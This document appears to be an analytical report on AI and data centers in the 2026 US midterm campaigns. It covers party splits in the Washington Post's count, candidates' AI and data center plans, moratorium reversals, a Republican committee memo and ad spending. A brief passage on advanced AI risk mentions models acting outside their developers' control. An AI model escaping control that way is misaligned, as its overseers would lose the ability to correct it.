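The *Washington Post* also gave a percentage for each party on the subjects within "AI and data centers," and Gizmodo reprinted seven of these pairs of percentages. The two columns after the subject show the *Post*'s figures. The last two columns give estimates of how many times as likely a Democrat is to raise the subject as a Republican, among candidates who mention AI.

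| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Ratio if Democrats are 60% of candidates who mention AI | Ratio if they are 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI harms | 90% | 10% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Data centers | 84% | 16% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Use by police and the military | 77% | 23% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Children's safety | 76% | 24% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Broad AI benefits | 70% | 30% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
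| China and national security | 24% | 76% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Gizmodo wrote that Democrats who made AI an issue spoke about data centers "84% of the time as opposed to 16% for Republicans." These figures must mean that 84% of the candidates who raised data centers were Democrats and 16% were Republicans, not that 84% of these Democrats and 16% of the Republicans raised them. All seven pairs of figures add up to 100%, which rates calculated separately for each party would have no reason to do. (The *Post* may have counted policies or mentions rather than candidates, but the figures would still be shares of a total.) They also leave out independents, such as Dan Osborn, who ran for the Senate in Nebraska.

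A split like this means little without the Democratic share of all candidates who mention AI. If that share were also 84%, the candidates who mention AI would be equally interested in data centers in both parties. Neither Gizmodo nor PBS reports that share, beyond Clara Ence Morse's remark that Democrats were much more likely to discuss AI.

The last two columns therefore use two possible values. Let b be the Democratic share of candidates who mention AI, and s the Democratic share of those who raise a given subject. The ratio is s/(1 − s) divided by b/(1 − b). For data centers, s is 84%, so s/(1 − s) is 84/16, or 5.25. If Democrats are three times as likely as Republicans to mention AI, and the parties field equal numbers of candidates, b is 75% and b/(1 − b) is 3. The ratio is then 5.25/3, or 1.75.

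Which party is more likely to bring up jobs depends on b, the Democratic share of candidates who mention AI. Democrats who mention AI are more likely to bring up jobs if b is 60%, but Republicans are if b is 75%. The same is true of AI's benefits. Democrats make up 70% of the candidates who mention benefits, which looks odd for the party that is more negative about AI, but may only reflect how many Democrats wrote about AI at all. The order of the subjects is the same for any value of b, with general harms the most Democratic and China the most Republican. Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to raise China only if they made up less than 24% of the candidates who mention AI, which would contradict Morse.

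### Democratic plans

Abdul El-Sayed, a former health director of Detroit, won Michigan's Democratic Senate primary in August. His plan, Abdul for Senate's *Terms of Engagement for Data Centers* (2026), sets eight conditions. Data centers would have to pay for their own energy, keep their promises on jobs, and use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of evaporating it. They would also have to sign binding agreements to fund local improvements, such as buried power lines, and would not be allowed to make the grid less reliable. Communities would get "a meaningful say" in approvals, but El-Sayed didn't specify whether that included a veto.

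El-Sayed's AI plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), is much more radical. The public would appoint or elect a majority of the board at every company developing frontier AI (the most capable models). The public would also own a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, as Bernie Sanders had proposed in a bill, and every American would get a yearly dividend. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up controlling interests in frontier developers. El-Sayed proposed public ownership, although Gizmodo's summary mentions "private ownership."

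The plan's safety proposals include an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration that would evaluate frontier models before release. AI that companies use to build other AI would face the same review as the models it produces, and the plan would limit AI agents' creation of more agents. El-Sayed also wanted a treaty covering AI development above a threshold of computing power, with authority to pause dangerous work. He gave no figure for the threshold, or for the tax on automation that would pay for retraining and longer unemployment benefits. The campaign counted 22 proposals and called him the first candidate to propose public control of AI (Abdul for Senate's *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026)).

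Mallory McMorrow, a state senator who lost to him in the primary, spread her proposals over several plans. She began with children. As Axios' *Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow has a plan for kids' online safety* (2026) reported in February, she wanted to:

- ban cellphones in classrooms
- make social media accounts private by default for minors
- keep features such as "infinite scroll" from users under 14, and limit push notifications
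- forbid chatbots to present themselves as licensed professionals
- expand the federal law on children's online privacy and pass a general data privacy law

Only the chatbot rule is specifically about AI, and the rest is social media policy that a candidate could have proposed several years earlier. The chatbot rule would still let a chatbot act as a child's friend or companion, as long as it didn't pose as a therapist or doctor.

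McMorrow's later plans dealt with AI more directly. Her jobs plan included a "token tax" on commercial AI use, based on the number of tokens (small units of text) a model processes. The tax would fund apprenticeships in work that AI can't easily replace. She also issued a safety plan with transparency rules for AI companies and export controls to keep AI chips from China, according to Planet Detroit (2026). Gander Newsroom (2026) found her data center plan similar to El-Sayed's but more specific. It included a community reinvestment fund and required union labor.

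The third main candidate in that primary, Representative Haley Stevens, had no separate AI plan. Her campaign pointed to a bill that would take federal funding from investor-owned utilities that raise their rates twice within a year. Michigan law already makes utilities wait 12 months between requests, but under the bill, a utility could raise rates in the second and third years only if it cut executive pay by twice the percentage of the increase.

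None of the three told Planet Detroit that they supported a moratorium on data centers. Chris Gilmer-Hill of the Michigan Environmental Justice Coalition suspected that they feared alienating construction and utility unions. That could be true of McMorrow and Stevens, who were each endorsed by a union in a pro-data center group. It is less convincing for El-Sayed, because his main union backer, the United Auto Workers, did not belong to the group. Although he did not back a moratorium, he was willing to put half of the AI industry under public ownership.

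As a New York state legislator, Alex Bores co-authored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and bar them from releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage (Tech Brew (2025)). In February 2026, while running for a House seat in Manhattan, he published an eight-part national AI plan. For frontier models, he proposed independent safety testing, confidential disclosures to regulators and accountability for systems that cause demonstrable harm, according to Particle.news' *Bores Unveils Eight-Point National AI Plan in High-Profile NY-12 Race*.

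Bores was friendlier to data centers than most Democrats were. He offered to cut red tape for those that ran on renewable energy and paid for grid upgrades. He placed himself between people on the right who "just want to let it rip" and people on the left who want to "put the genie back in the bottle" (Axios, *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*, 2026).

In April Bores added details of an "AI dividend," which would pay Americans only if AI displaced workers on a meaningful scale. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) lists a token tax and public stakes in frontier companies among its funding sources. Bores described his dividend as insurance, whereas El-Sayed's would start at once. Their ideas were otherwise similar, and McMorrow also proposed a token tax. Bores lost his primary too. If the *Post* counted only candidates who were still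 running in mid-August, its figures include El-Sayed's plans but not those of Bores or McMorrow.

### Republican plans

Republican candidates more often backed a bill or the president's policy than wrote their own plan. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was up for reelection, wanted to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips (Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026)). Such controls are meant to slow China down without slowing American companies. They should work because training advanced models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, and companies in the US and allied countries design and make the best ones. Supporting export controls also carries little political risk at home, since they don't put anything in voters' neighborhoods.

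In Michigan, Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's Republican opponent in November, endorsed Trump's AI framework, which would speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure and protect households from the costs of data centers. McMorrow and Stevens wanted similar protection for households. Faster permits would help companies build sooner, while El-Sayed and McMorrow both wanted to give communities more power, for instance by banning nondisclosure agreements.

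Representative Byron Donalds, running for governor of Florida, also followed the president. "You don't need a yearlong moratorium," he said in a clip that Desjardins and Anderson broadcast, and he argued that Florida could benefit economically while lawmakers worked out how to address voters' concerns. In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton, who was running for the Senate, took up a subject that the *Post* found to be mostly Democratic. In August he proposed making data centers legally liable for chatbots that undermine children's safety. Holding data centers liable is odd, because their owners often rent out the computers and have no part in designing the chatbots.

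Other Republicans appealed to local control. Zach Nunn of Iowa had 33 data centers operating in his district and 31 more planned, the most of any Republican incumbent in a competitive House race. In *The Data Center Boom Is Colliding With the Midterms* (2026), he called Iowa a model of "AI leadership" but said his constituents were right to be wary of higher bills and "sweetheart deals for out-of-state tech companies." Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused construction in August for a similar reason, saying the companies had not worked with local governments.

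Activists with ties to the Tea Party, the conservative movement of the early 2010s, pressed Republicans to go further. A spokesperson for one group, Humans First, told them to "get their heads out of the sand" (Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026)). The aim of outbuilding China can conflict with local control, because letting counties refuse data centers slows building. Nunn endorsed both aims in the statement without choosing between them.

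### The AI Pact

In August more than 15 candidates signed the AI Pact, a set of five promises about data centers and AI. The signers promise to support mandatory safety reviews for AI models, an AI dividend for workers, and the right of consumers and companies to sue over harm that a model causes. They also promise to support data center policies that "would ban tax breaks, backroom deals, and excessive energy usage."

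The pact is an offshoot of the Political Integrity Project, a group that opposes money in politics and has a similar pledge for candidates. A progressive political action committee funds the pact. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, one of the founders, said they worked out the promises with AI safety groups and other organizations, but that no safety group or tech company funded the pact directly.

All the signers in August were Democrats except Osborn, the independent running against Ricketts. The Democrats included Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's opponent in Texas; William Lawrence, the House nominee in Michigan's 7th district; and Justin Pearson, a Tennessee legislator known for fighting pollution from the data centers of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The list shows which candidates wanted a public commitment on AI, but the fifteen or so signers were too small a share of the candidates for Congress and governor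 to show what Democrats in general thought.

The pact does not include a moratorium. Lobo-Lewis described the terms as a minimum that candidates with close ties to labor could accept, since several unions support data center construction. Osborn said that data centers could bring "a lot of jobs" but that a time-out didn't seem "like a horrible thing."

Few of the ideas were exclusive to the left. By August the White House was developing a voluntary safety review for AI models and had encouraged companies to sign a voluntary pledge to shield households from higher electricity bills. Trump had also met with AI executives about a dividend for workers. The pact's signers and the administration differed mostly over whether companies should be required to participate. The difference is substantial because a company can leave a voluntary review when the results are inconvenient.

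### The risks of advanced AI

Some of these proposals address the danger that the most capable AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. The *Post*'s published list of subjects has no separate category for these dangers. They may fall under "broad AI harms," along with complaints such as low-quality AI content online. Data centers made up by far the largest share of policies, so the risks of advanced AI could only have been a modest part of what candidates wrote.

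Proposals about dangerous models were a minority even in the platforms of candidates who took them seriously. By a rough count, they make up eight of El-Sayed's 22 proposals, including the testing agency, biosecurity rules and the treaty. Bores listed frontier safety alongside children, privacy, deepfakes, data centers and work. Luke Bronin of Connecticut proposed spreading AI's wealth and retraining workers, according to Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* in February. *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, by the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, suggests five subjects to candidates, and only the last is about powerful systems that companies develop in secret.

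A few candidates wrote a separate section on the dangers of AI. Elijah Manley, a Florida Democrat, wrote on his campaign website that the most advanced models might soon help people make chemical or biological weapons, or act outside their developers' control. He cited a proposal by the AI company Anthropic to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

The debate continued after the *Post*'s count. Sanders called for a pause in AI development in August, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. El-Sayed responded by backing a pause and conceding that his own plan did not go far enough, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed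 Backs Development Pause* (2026). Most prominent Democrats did not back a pause. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that the party's likely presidential candidates were avoiding the question. In late September lawmakers still agreed on little, according to Nix's *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (2026).

Concern in Congress was wider than these campaigns suggest. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (28%) in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. An AI model did the first round of grading, and Amram checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members, so the House figure is less reliable. Making a statement at a hearing also takes much less commitment than making a promise to voters.

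### Whether the parties had a line on AI

*Newsweek*'s AI Policy Scorecard, published in September, partly tests Morse's remark that neither party yet had a position on AI. It rates 537 members of Congress based on their votes, the bills they sponsored and their public statements (Newsroom America's *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026)). Scores run from 1 for AI skeptics to 5 for AI boosters.

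Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Morse's remark is therefore right about four of the five subjects but wrong about data centers, the subject candidates raised most.

The more members of the same party differ, the less party predicts a candidate's score, and the averages don't show how much they differ. If scores in each party followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a randomly chosen Republican would score higher on data centers than a randomly chosen Democrat about 93% of the time. On national security, where the averages were 3.9 for Democrats and 4.4 for Republicans, the figure would be about 67%, closer to the 50% expected if party made no difference.

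National security is also an issue where the *Post*'s percentages don't show the parties' positions. Republicans were 76% of the candidates who raised China and national security, yet the two parties in Congress differed by only half a point. Democrats campaigned on competing with China less often, but they mostly agreed with Republicans about it, and Stevens made the same argument in Michigan.

An earlier count seems to contradict *Newsweek*. A reporter for the Washington news site NOTUS classified about 250 members of Congress as positive, negative or mixed on AI, and found a strikingly partisan split. But the reporter gave each member one label for AI as a whole, and rated a Republican senator "positive" on the basis of an article supporting faster permits for AI infrastructure. Because the label also covered data centers, a disagreement about building them would look like a disagreement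 about AI. The reporter also called the method "inherently subjective," and *Newsweek*'s scores involve the same kind of judgment.

The scorecard covers only sitting members of Congress, while Morse was talking about candidates, so it leaves out El-Sayed, McMorrow, Bores and Osborn, as well as Republican outsiders who ran against data centers. Individual scores also don't always follow party. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, an overall 3.4, on the booster side of the scale. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had a mixed record on data centers and a rating of 3.2.

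The parties also differed more in Congress than in what they told voters. In advertisements from January to August, Republicans and Democrats made largely the same case against data centers: too many tax breaks, higher electricity bills and too little control (MPR News (2026)). *Newsweek*'s scores rest partly on votes and statements from before data centers became unpopular, so a Republican's recent turn against them would take time to show in the scores.

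## How both parties changed position on data centers, August to October 2026

Many of those Republicans changed position in August 2026, around the last large round of primaries. Michigan and Kansas voted on August 4, Wisconsin on August 11, and Florida and Wyoming on August 18.

In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed narrowly won the Democratic nomination for the Senate over Haley Stevens, after Mallory McMorrow had dropped out. By then he had hardened his position on data centers. His January plan set conditions for them without stopping them, but at a rally in front of a construction site he said officials could not approve any more "until we have federal-level guardrails." Cama and Crampton (2026), in *Data center foes win big in Tuesday's primaries*, report that he endorsed state and local moratoriums but not a federal one, while according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*,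 he also called for a federal one. Data centers were not the centerpiece of his campaign, as Tamara Keith of NPR noted, so his win is weak evidence of how voters view them.

William Lawrence's win in Michigan's 7th district is better evidence. He wanted a federal moratorium on data centers, made them the subject of his first television ad and beat two better-funded Democrats who preferred to let communities decide. Companies had proposed four data centers in the district since he entered the race.

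In Kansas, State Senator Cindy Holscher first welcomed more data centers, then called for a statewide moratorium, and went on to win the Democratic nomination for governor. Her main opponent took a middle position. In the Republican primary, State Senator Ty Masterson won easily even though opponents attacked him for supporting tax incentives for data centers.

Francesca Hong, who centered her campaign for governor of Wisconsin on a data center moratorium, lost narrowly to David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive. One poll had given her a 22-point lead, and on August 8 Keith reported that recent polls still favored her. Crowley had suspended his campaign, then restarted it with the support of Governor Tony Evers. He wanted each community to have a veto over data centers, and argued that a statewide moratorium would block them even in communities that wanted them.

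Semafor reported that 88% of Democrats in the poll that had Hong ahead thought the downsides of data centers outweighed the benefits. Hong got less than half the vote, so if primary voters felt the same way, at least 38% of them held that view but voted for someone else. Those voters didn't have to choose a candidate who favored the industry, because all of Hong's rivals had promised at a debate to end tax incentives for data centers and to require union labor. Party leaders also worried that a socialist would lose in November.

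Crowley's Republican opponent, Representative Tom Tiffany, immediately began calling him "Data Center David," although Tiffany had described data centers as "exciting new technology" a few months earlier. *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* (Weigel, 2026) found only minor differences between the candidates' policies. Both men wanted communities to have a say and data centers to pay for their own electricity.

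A week later, the Republican Chuck Gray won the primary for Wyoming's open House seat after calling for a federal ban. Liban Mohamed, a Democrat who campaigned for a crackdown, had lost in Utah's 1st district in June. A tally of such wins and losses wouldn't mean much, since reporters singled out races where data centers had come up. But the results gave candidates in both parties reason to think that defending data centers was riskier than attacking them.

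### Five reversals

In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, boasted that a $40 billion investment by Google made his state "the epicenter of AI development." On June 10, 2026, he told regulators to make data centers pay for all the electrical infrastructure that serves them, according to North Channel Star's *Abbott pauses Texas data center projects pending state audit* (2026). On August 3 he ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the Texas grid, and said no project could move forward until regulators finished the audit. He also promised to work with the legislature to repeal the industry's tax breaks.

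Abbott's order concerns grid connections and is narrower than a moratorium on construction. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centers could face delays, but that the order doesn't cover many other projects. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts the requests to connect at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, with about 90% from data centers. Companies are unlikely to build more than a fraction of that. Cobler's *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026) reports that industry leaders welcomed the audit, perhaps because removing speculative projects from the queue would help companies with serious ones. At the end of August, an industry advocacy group, Build American AI, was still presenting Texas as a model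 for other states, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, argued that if he were serious he would call a special session and repeal the tax breaks before the election.

**Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania.** In June 2025 Shapiro, a Democrat, said he was "proud" of Amazon's $20 billion investment. In February 2026 he introduced standards for data centers and offered faster permits to developers who met them. On August 18 he signed an executive order that withdrew the faster permits and put much more pressure on developers to accept the standards. The standards require developers to supply or pay for their own power, draw a rising share of it from clean sources, and create at least 50 well-paid permanent jobs. The state will also not issue permits for a project until it has all its local approvals.

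In his speech at the signing ceremony, Shapiro said developers who rejected the order's standards would have "no pathway" to the approvals they needed (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Governor Shapiro’s Remarks as Prepared for Delivery at the Signing Ceremony*). However, Meyer (2026) explains in *What Shapiro’s new data center order does* that these developers can still apply, but must submit every application before the state issues a single permit. The administration expects this requirement to make large projects nearly impossible. Shapiro also kept the state's sales tax exemption for data centers that comply, which could cost over $2 billion by mid-2031.

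Shapiro blamed speculators for the change. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026) counts 58 projects that had approached the state's environmental agency. Fifteen had applied for a permit, and five had all the permits required for their first phase. Speculative projects can raise household bills even if nobody builds them, because they inflate demand forecasts. But Shapiro was also running for re-election, and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, was calling for a pause, as WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026) reports.

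In 2025 Vivek Ramaswamy, who later became the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, wanted friendlier regulation for anyone building "an AI data center or Bitcoin mining firm or whatever." On July 27, 2026, when his Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, proposed her conditional moratorium, WYSU still described him as supportive of data centers. Ten days later he published a pledge that included his own moratorium, lasting until the legislature passed new rules. Vivek for Ohio's *Vivek's Ohioans-First Data Center Pledge* (2026) would also have data centers provide free electricity to nearby families, pay full property taxes to fund relief for homeowners, and protect farmland.

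Ramaswamy's pledge of free electricity went further than the plans of other candidates, who mostly asked data centers to cover their own costs. Signal Ohio (2026) found that he had not dealt with the technical and regulatory obstacles to it. Acton's campaign called the pledge a "scam" to distract voters from his record and his personal investments in data centers, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). Much of what both candidates proposed would need the legislature's approval.

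In early August, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted communities to decide on data centers and wanted any extra tax revenue to go toward property tax refunds. On August 20 he backed a one-year moratorium in Michigan, though not a national one (Cama 2026, *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*). That put him close to his opponent, El-Sayed. State officials would have to impose the moratorium, so Rogers would have no power to enact or block it as a senator.

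Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had signed his state's tax breaks for data centers, but in February 2026 he proposed suspending them. By August 19 he had halted new sales tax exemptions until lawmakers set tougher standards, according to Fortune (2026). Companies could still build in Illinois, but without the exemption.

The three sitting governors in this group left developers a way to build. Ramaswamy and Rogers, who held no office, called for statewide halts. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, is an exception because she ordered a one-year ban on large new data centers in July.

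Weigel argued that each party was turning against data centers only in states where it hoped to regain power. Abbott and Ramaswamy don't fit that pattern, because Republicans already governed Texas and Ohio. Fear of losing seems to explain their reversals better. Weigel also questioned whether the new positions would last past November. That doubt is harder to dismiss, because so many of them depended on legislatures that would not meet until 2027.

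### Which party turned first

Accounts differ on what the *Post*'s second study, of politicians' online posts from 2024 to 2026, found about how the two parties moved. Brookings wrote on August 25 that both parties had become more negative about data centers and that Republicans "were more negative than Democrats." A day later, Clara Ence Morse told Desjardins and Anderson that her colleague Jeremy Merrill had just found that Republicans had become more negative than positive in the previous few weeks, "following the Democrats."

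Brookings compared one party with the other, while Morse compared each party's negative statements with its positive ones. Both could be right if Republicans turned later but more sharply, and were the more negative party by late August. But Republicans were still mostly positive until a few weeks earlier, when Democrats had already turned, so they are unlikely to have been the more negative party over the whole period. Brookings may also have misread a finding that Republicans were more negative *than positive*. Morse worked with the person who did the analysis, so her order of events is more likely to be correct, although she gave no figures and was speaking in a television interview.

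### The Republican memo on Ohio

On August 19, Isenstadt (2026) published a memo in *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, had sent the one-page memo, headed "Ohio Data Center Risk," to leading AI companies. It concerned Senator Jon Husted, who as Ohio's lieutenant governor had supported tax breaks for data centers and encouraged towns to build them. His Democratic opponent, former senator Sherrod Brown, was attacking him for this in advertisements.

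Citing its own polling, the committee claimed that data centers were hurting Husted "more than any other thing in this race" and that Brown's attacks worked better than traditional ones because they gave voters new information. It also warned the companies that if Husted lost and data centers were blamed, politicians elsewhere would "not go near the next one."

In its memo, the committee asked the companies to repair data centers' reputation themselves by explaining "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one." It wrote that campaigns and party committees could not fix a whole industry's "toxic brand." Katie Harbath, who used to work for the committee, read the memo as a "bat signal" for companies and outside groups to spend money, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout*.

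The memo deserves some weight as evidence because the committee polls its own races, needs to know what is hurting its candidates, and was admitting something embarrassing about a Republican senator. But the committee was also asking for help, which gave it reasons to exaggerate. The more damage it attributed to data centers, the stronger its case that the companies owed Husted help. Blaming the industry also drew attention away from his record and the committee's own spending. One Republican operative told Axios that the committee should "stop trying to shake down these tech companies" and start using the money it had already raised from them.

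The memo's description of the race also suited a request for money. The committee called the race a "dead heat," according to ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026), while a Fox News poll from the previous week had Brown ahead by 8 points. The committee's private poll may have been more accurate, but people are more willing to donate to a campaign they think could go either way.

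The committee also made a lopsided comparison. It wrote that voters overwhelmingly preferred a Republican who would let communities vote on data centers and make companies pay for their own power and water over a Democrat who would stop construction altogether, "which will cause America to lose the AI race to China." Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026) quotes the passage. If the committee's pollster used similar wording, respondents heard a popular Republican position and then a Democratic one with a frightening consequence. Voters in Wisconsin, for example, did not face that choice, because Crowley also wanted local approval and companies that paid their own way.

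Northeastern University describes a burst of Republican statements on data centers after the memo leaked. Rogers announced his support for a moratorium the next day, and Abbott publicized his pause again. But the memo can't have caused most of the Republican shift. Abbott had ordered the audit 16 days before the leak, and Ramaswamy had made his pledge 13 days before it. On the day of the leak, Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan began airing an advertisement about his vote against money for data centers, so he must have recorded the advertisement earlier.

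Husted introduced legislation to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. He told an interviewer that this was "not really a shift" because he had always tried to hold the companies accountable, MPR News reported.

### The case for building them

President Trump continued to defend data centers. He said on August 19 that if he were a mayor or governor, he would "absolutely want" one because "the jobs are enormous" and so were the taxes, and that a place that refused would be left behind. He conceded that data centers could use "a little public relations help." In March, his administration had released a voluntary pledge on electricity bills. Companies that sign it promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades their projects need. By August, 23 governors had also signed it, all Republicans, though spokespeople for two Democratic governors told Weigel that the White House had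 never contacted them about it.

Trump is right that there are many construction jobs. Building union leaders say their membership is growing faster than they have ever seen (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). Union members often defend projects at town meetings, which executives rarely do.

There are far fewer permanent jobs. Shapiro's standards require at least $250 million in investment and 50 permanent jobs, or one job for every $5 million. Meta's $10 billion site in Louisiana, with 300 to 500 permanent jobs, has one for every $20 million to $33 million. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told WHYY that the industry "supported 129,600 jobs" in Pennsylvania in 2024 and produced $1.9 billion in state and local taxes. But the coalition's figures don't show how many people a new AI data center would employ. Shapiro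 said in August 2026 that no AI data centers were operating in the state yet, so the figures must cover older kinds, and "supported" usually includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where employees spend their wages.

The evidence on taxes is more mixed. Ohio's sales tax exemption for data centers cost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, almost 12 times the $136 million the state had expected for fiscal 2025, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, paused new exemptions that month. He still thought the policy was worthwhile because it had helped bring in about $37 billion of investment over two years. The exemption cost about $2.1 billion over 2024 and 2025, or roughly six cents per dollar invested.

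Whether the exemption was a good deal depends on how many of the companies would have built in Ohio anyway. The state lost revenue only from those companies, so its loss is somewhere between zero and $2.1 billion. Business groups and unions warned that companies would go elsewhere without the exemption, but that becomes less likely as other states withdraw theirs.

A mayor and a governor can also disagree about whether a data center is worth having, although Trump spoke as if both should want one. Property taxes mostly go to local governments and schools, so a small county may gain a great deal from a large project. The state, meanwhile, gives up the sales tax on the equipment inside it. The county gains less where local officials have offered property tax breaks to attract the project. Ramaswamy wanted to end those local tax breaks in Ohio.

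Byron Donalds, who won Florida's Republican primary for governor, was less supportive of data centers than Trump. He opposed a yearlong moratorium because of the economic benefits of data centers, but spent more than $2 million on an advertisement promising to protect the state from those that raise bills. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he told voters at an August event that he didn't want a data center near their homes or his. In February he had cited northern Virginia, where a data center stood across from someone's front door, as the outcome to avoid. A state law had let communities reject data centers since May, so residents who objected had less need for a statewide halt. The Democratic nominee, David Jolly, wanted a moratorium until the state had studied the full effects.

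Supporters of data centers also argued that the United States needs them to stay ahead of China in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson, campaigning with Barrett in Michigan, called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect right now." The argument is much stronger against a national halt, which Lawrence and Gray wanted, than against a one-year pause in Michigan, because companies can move many of their projects to another state. But if a dozen large states stop building, companies may have nowhere suitable to go, even though each governor could still say that a single state makes little difference.

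Such halts would affect Republican states most. On October 12, CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) cited a count by Cleanview Research that found 75% of the data centers under construction, and 80% of those planned, in predominantly Republican states. Republican officials there had the most investment to lose, but they also faced many of the angriest residents. In August, Trump had told reporters, "If a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me."

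## Campaign advertising and AI industry money, 2026

Campaigns pay for airtime, so advertising is a stronger test of their priorities than the websites the *Post* counted, where adding an issue costs almost nothing. NPR used records from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads, to add up spending on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) puts the total from January to August at more than $45 million.

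Over $22 million of this supported Republicans and more than $21 million supported Democrats. Democrats ran 127 ads and Republicans 67, so the average Republican ad had about twice as much money behind it. Mentions of data centers were rare in January but reached 62 in June, passed 110 in July and came to about 164 in August. The last three months total about 336 mentions, but the two parties ran only 194 ads. NPR probably counted an ad again in each month it aired, so some of the rise comes from older ads that stayed on the air.

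NPR's $45 million total is small next to all campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that studies political ads, puts ad spending in House, Senate and governor's races at just under $3 billion between January 2025 and August 9, 2026 (*In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, 2026). NPR's total is about 1.5% of that. The two figures cover different periods, but adjusting for this would be unlikely to raise the share much above 2%.

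The split between the parties was even only because of Georgia, which received more than half of the Republican money. The race for governor there had $12.8 million in ads mentioning data centers, more than any other race. Six of the nine ads attacked Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, who lost a June runoff to the health care billionaire Rick Jackson. Outside Georgia, Republicans spent at most about $11 million and Democrats at least $18 million.

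### Ads that mention data centers and ads about them

The Georgia ads mentioned data centers as part of a case that Jones was corrupt, so a viewer could easily have thought the ads were about his honesty. NPR's total includes the full cost of such ads, however briefly they mention data centers.

AdImpact's own count is stricter because its staff tag each ad with at most three issues. Its *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) reports that by late August they had tagged data centers on broadcast ads worth $7.6 million. That is about a sixth of the sum NPR got from the same firm's data, and less than the cost of Georgia's nine ads alone. Part of the gap arises because the $7.6 million excludes cable, streaming and online ads. Broadcast accounts for 46% of all ad spending in Wesleyan's figures, so if data center ads had the usual mix, the overall total would be about $17 million. Much of the remaining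 $28 million in NPR's sum probably paid for ads in which data centers were a minor point.

AdImpact ranked data centers 43rd of 78 issues for the whole election cycle, between foreign policy and fundraising, with a little over 15,000 airings. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) puts broadcast airings in races for Congress and governor at about 1.7 million by mid-June. Data centers were therefore a main issue in less than 1% of airings, and the share would be even smaller if Wesleyan's total included July and August. But the issue was growing quickly, with about 12,000 of the 15,000 airings coming in July and August.

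Wesleyan's own coding of ads is consistent with this. Neither AI nor data centers appears in its lists of the 15 most common issues for each party in House and Senate races through August 2. The cost of living came up in 36% of pro-Democratic airings in House races, and immigration in 40% of pro-Republican ones. The least common issue on each list still appeared in about 9% to 12% of airings. Wesleyan may have coded some data center ads as energy policy, which was in 14% of pro-Democratic House airings, or as cost of living, since an ad about electricity bills could reasonably go under either.

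A few campaigns made data centers a main theme. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, had spent $2.4 million of the $7.6 million that AdImpact counted, on three ads. His supporters called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and accused him of "causing electric bills to spike by thousands of dollars." Tran estimates the extra cost at $300 to $400 a year for each household on Ohio's regional grid, so it would take several years to reach thousands.

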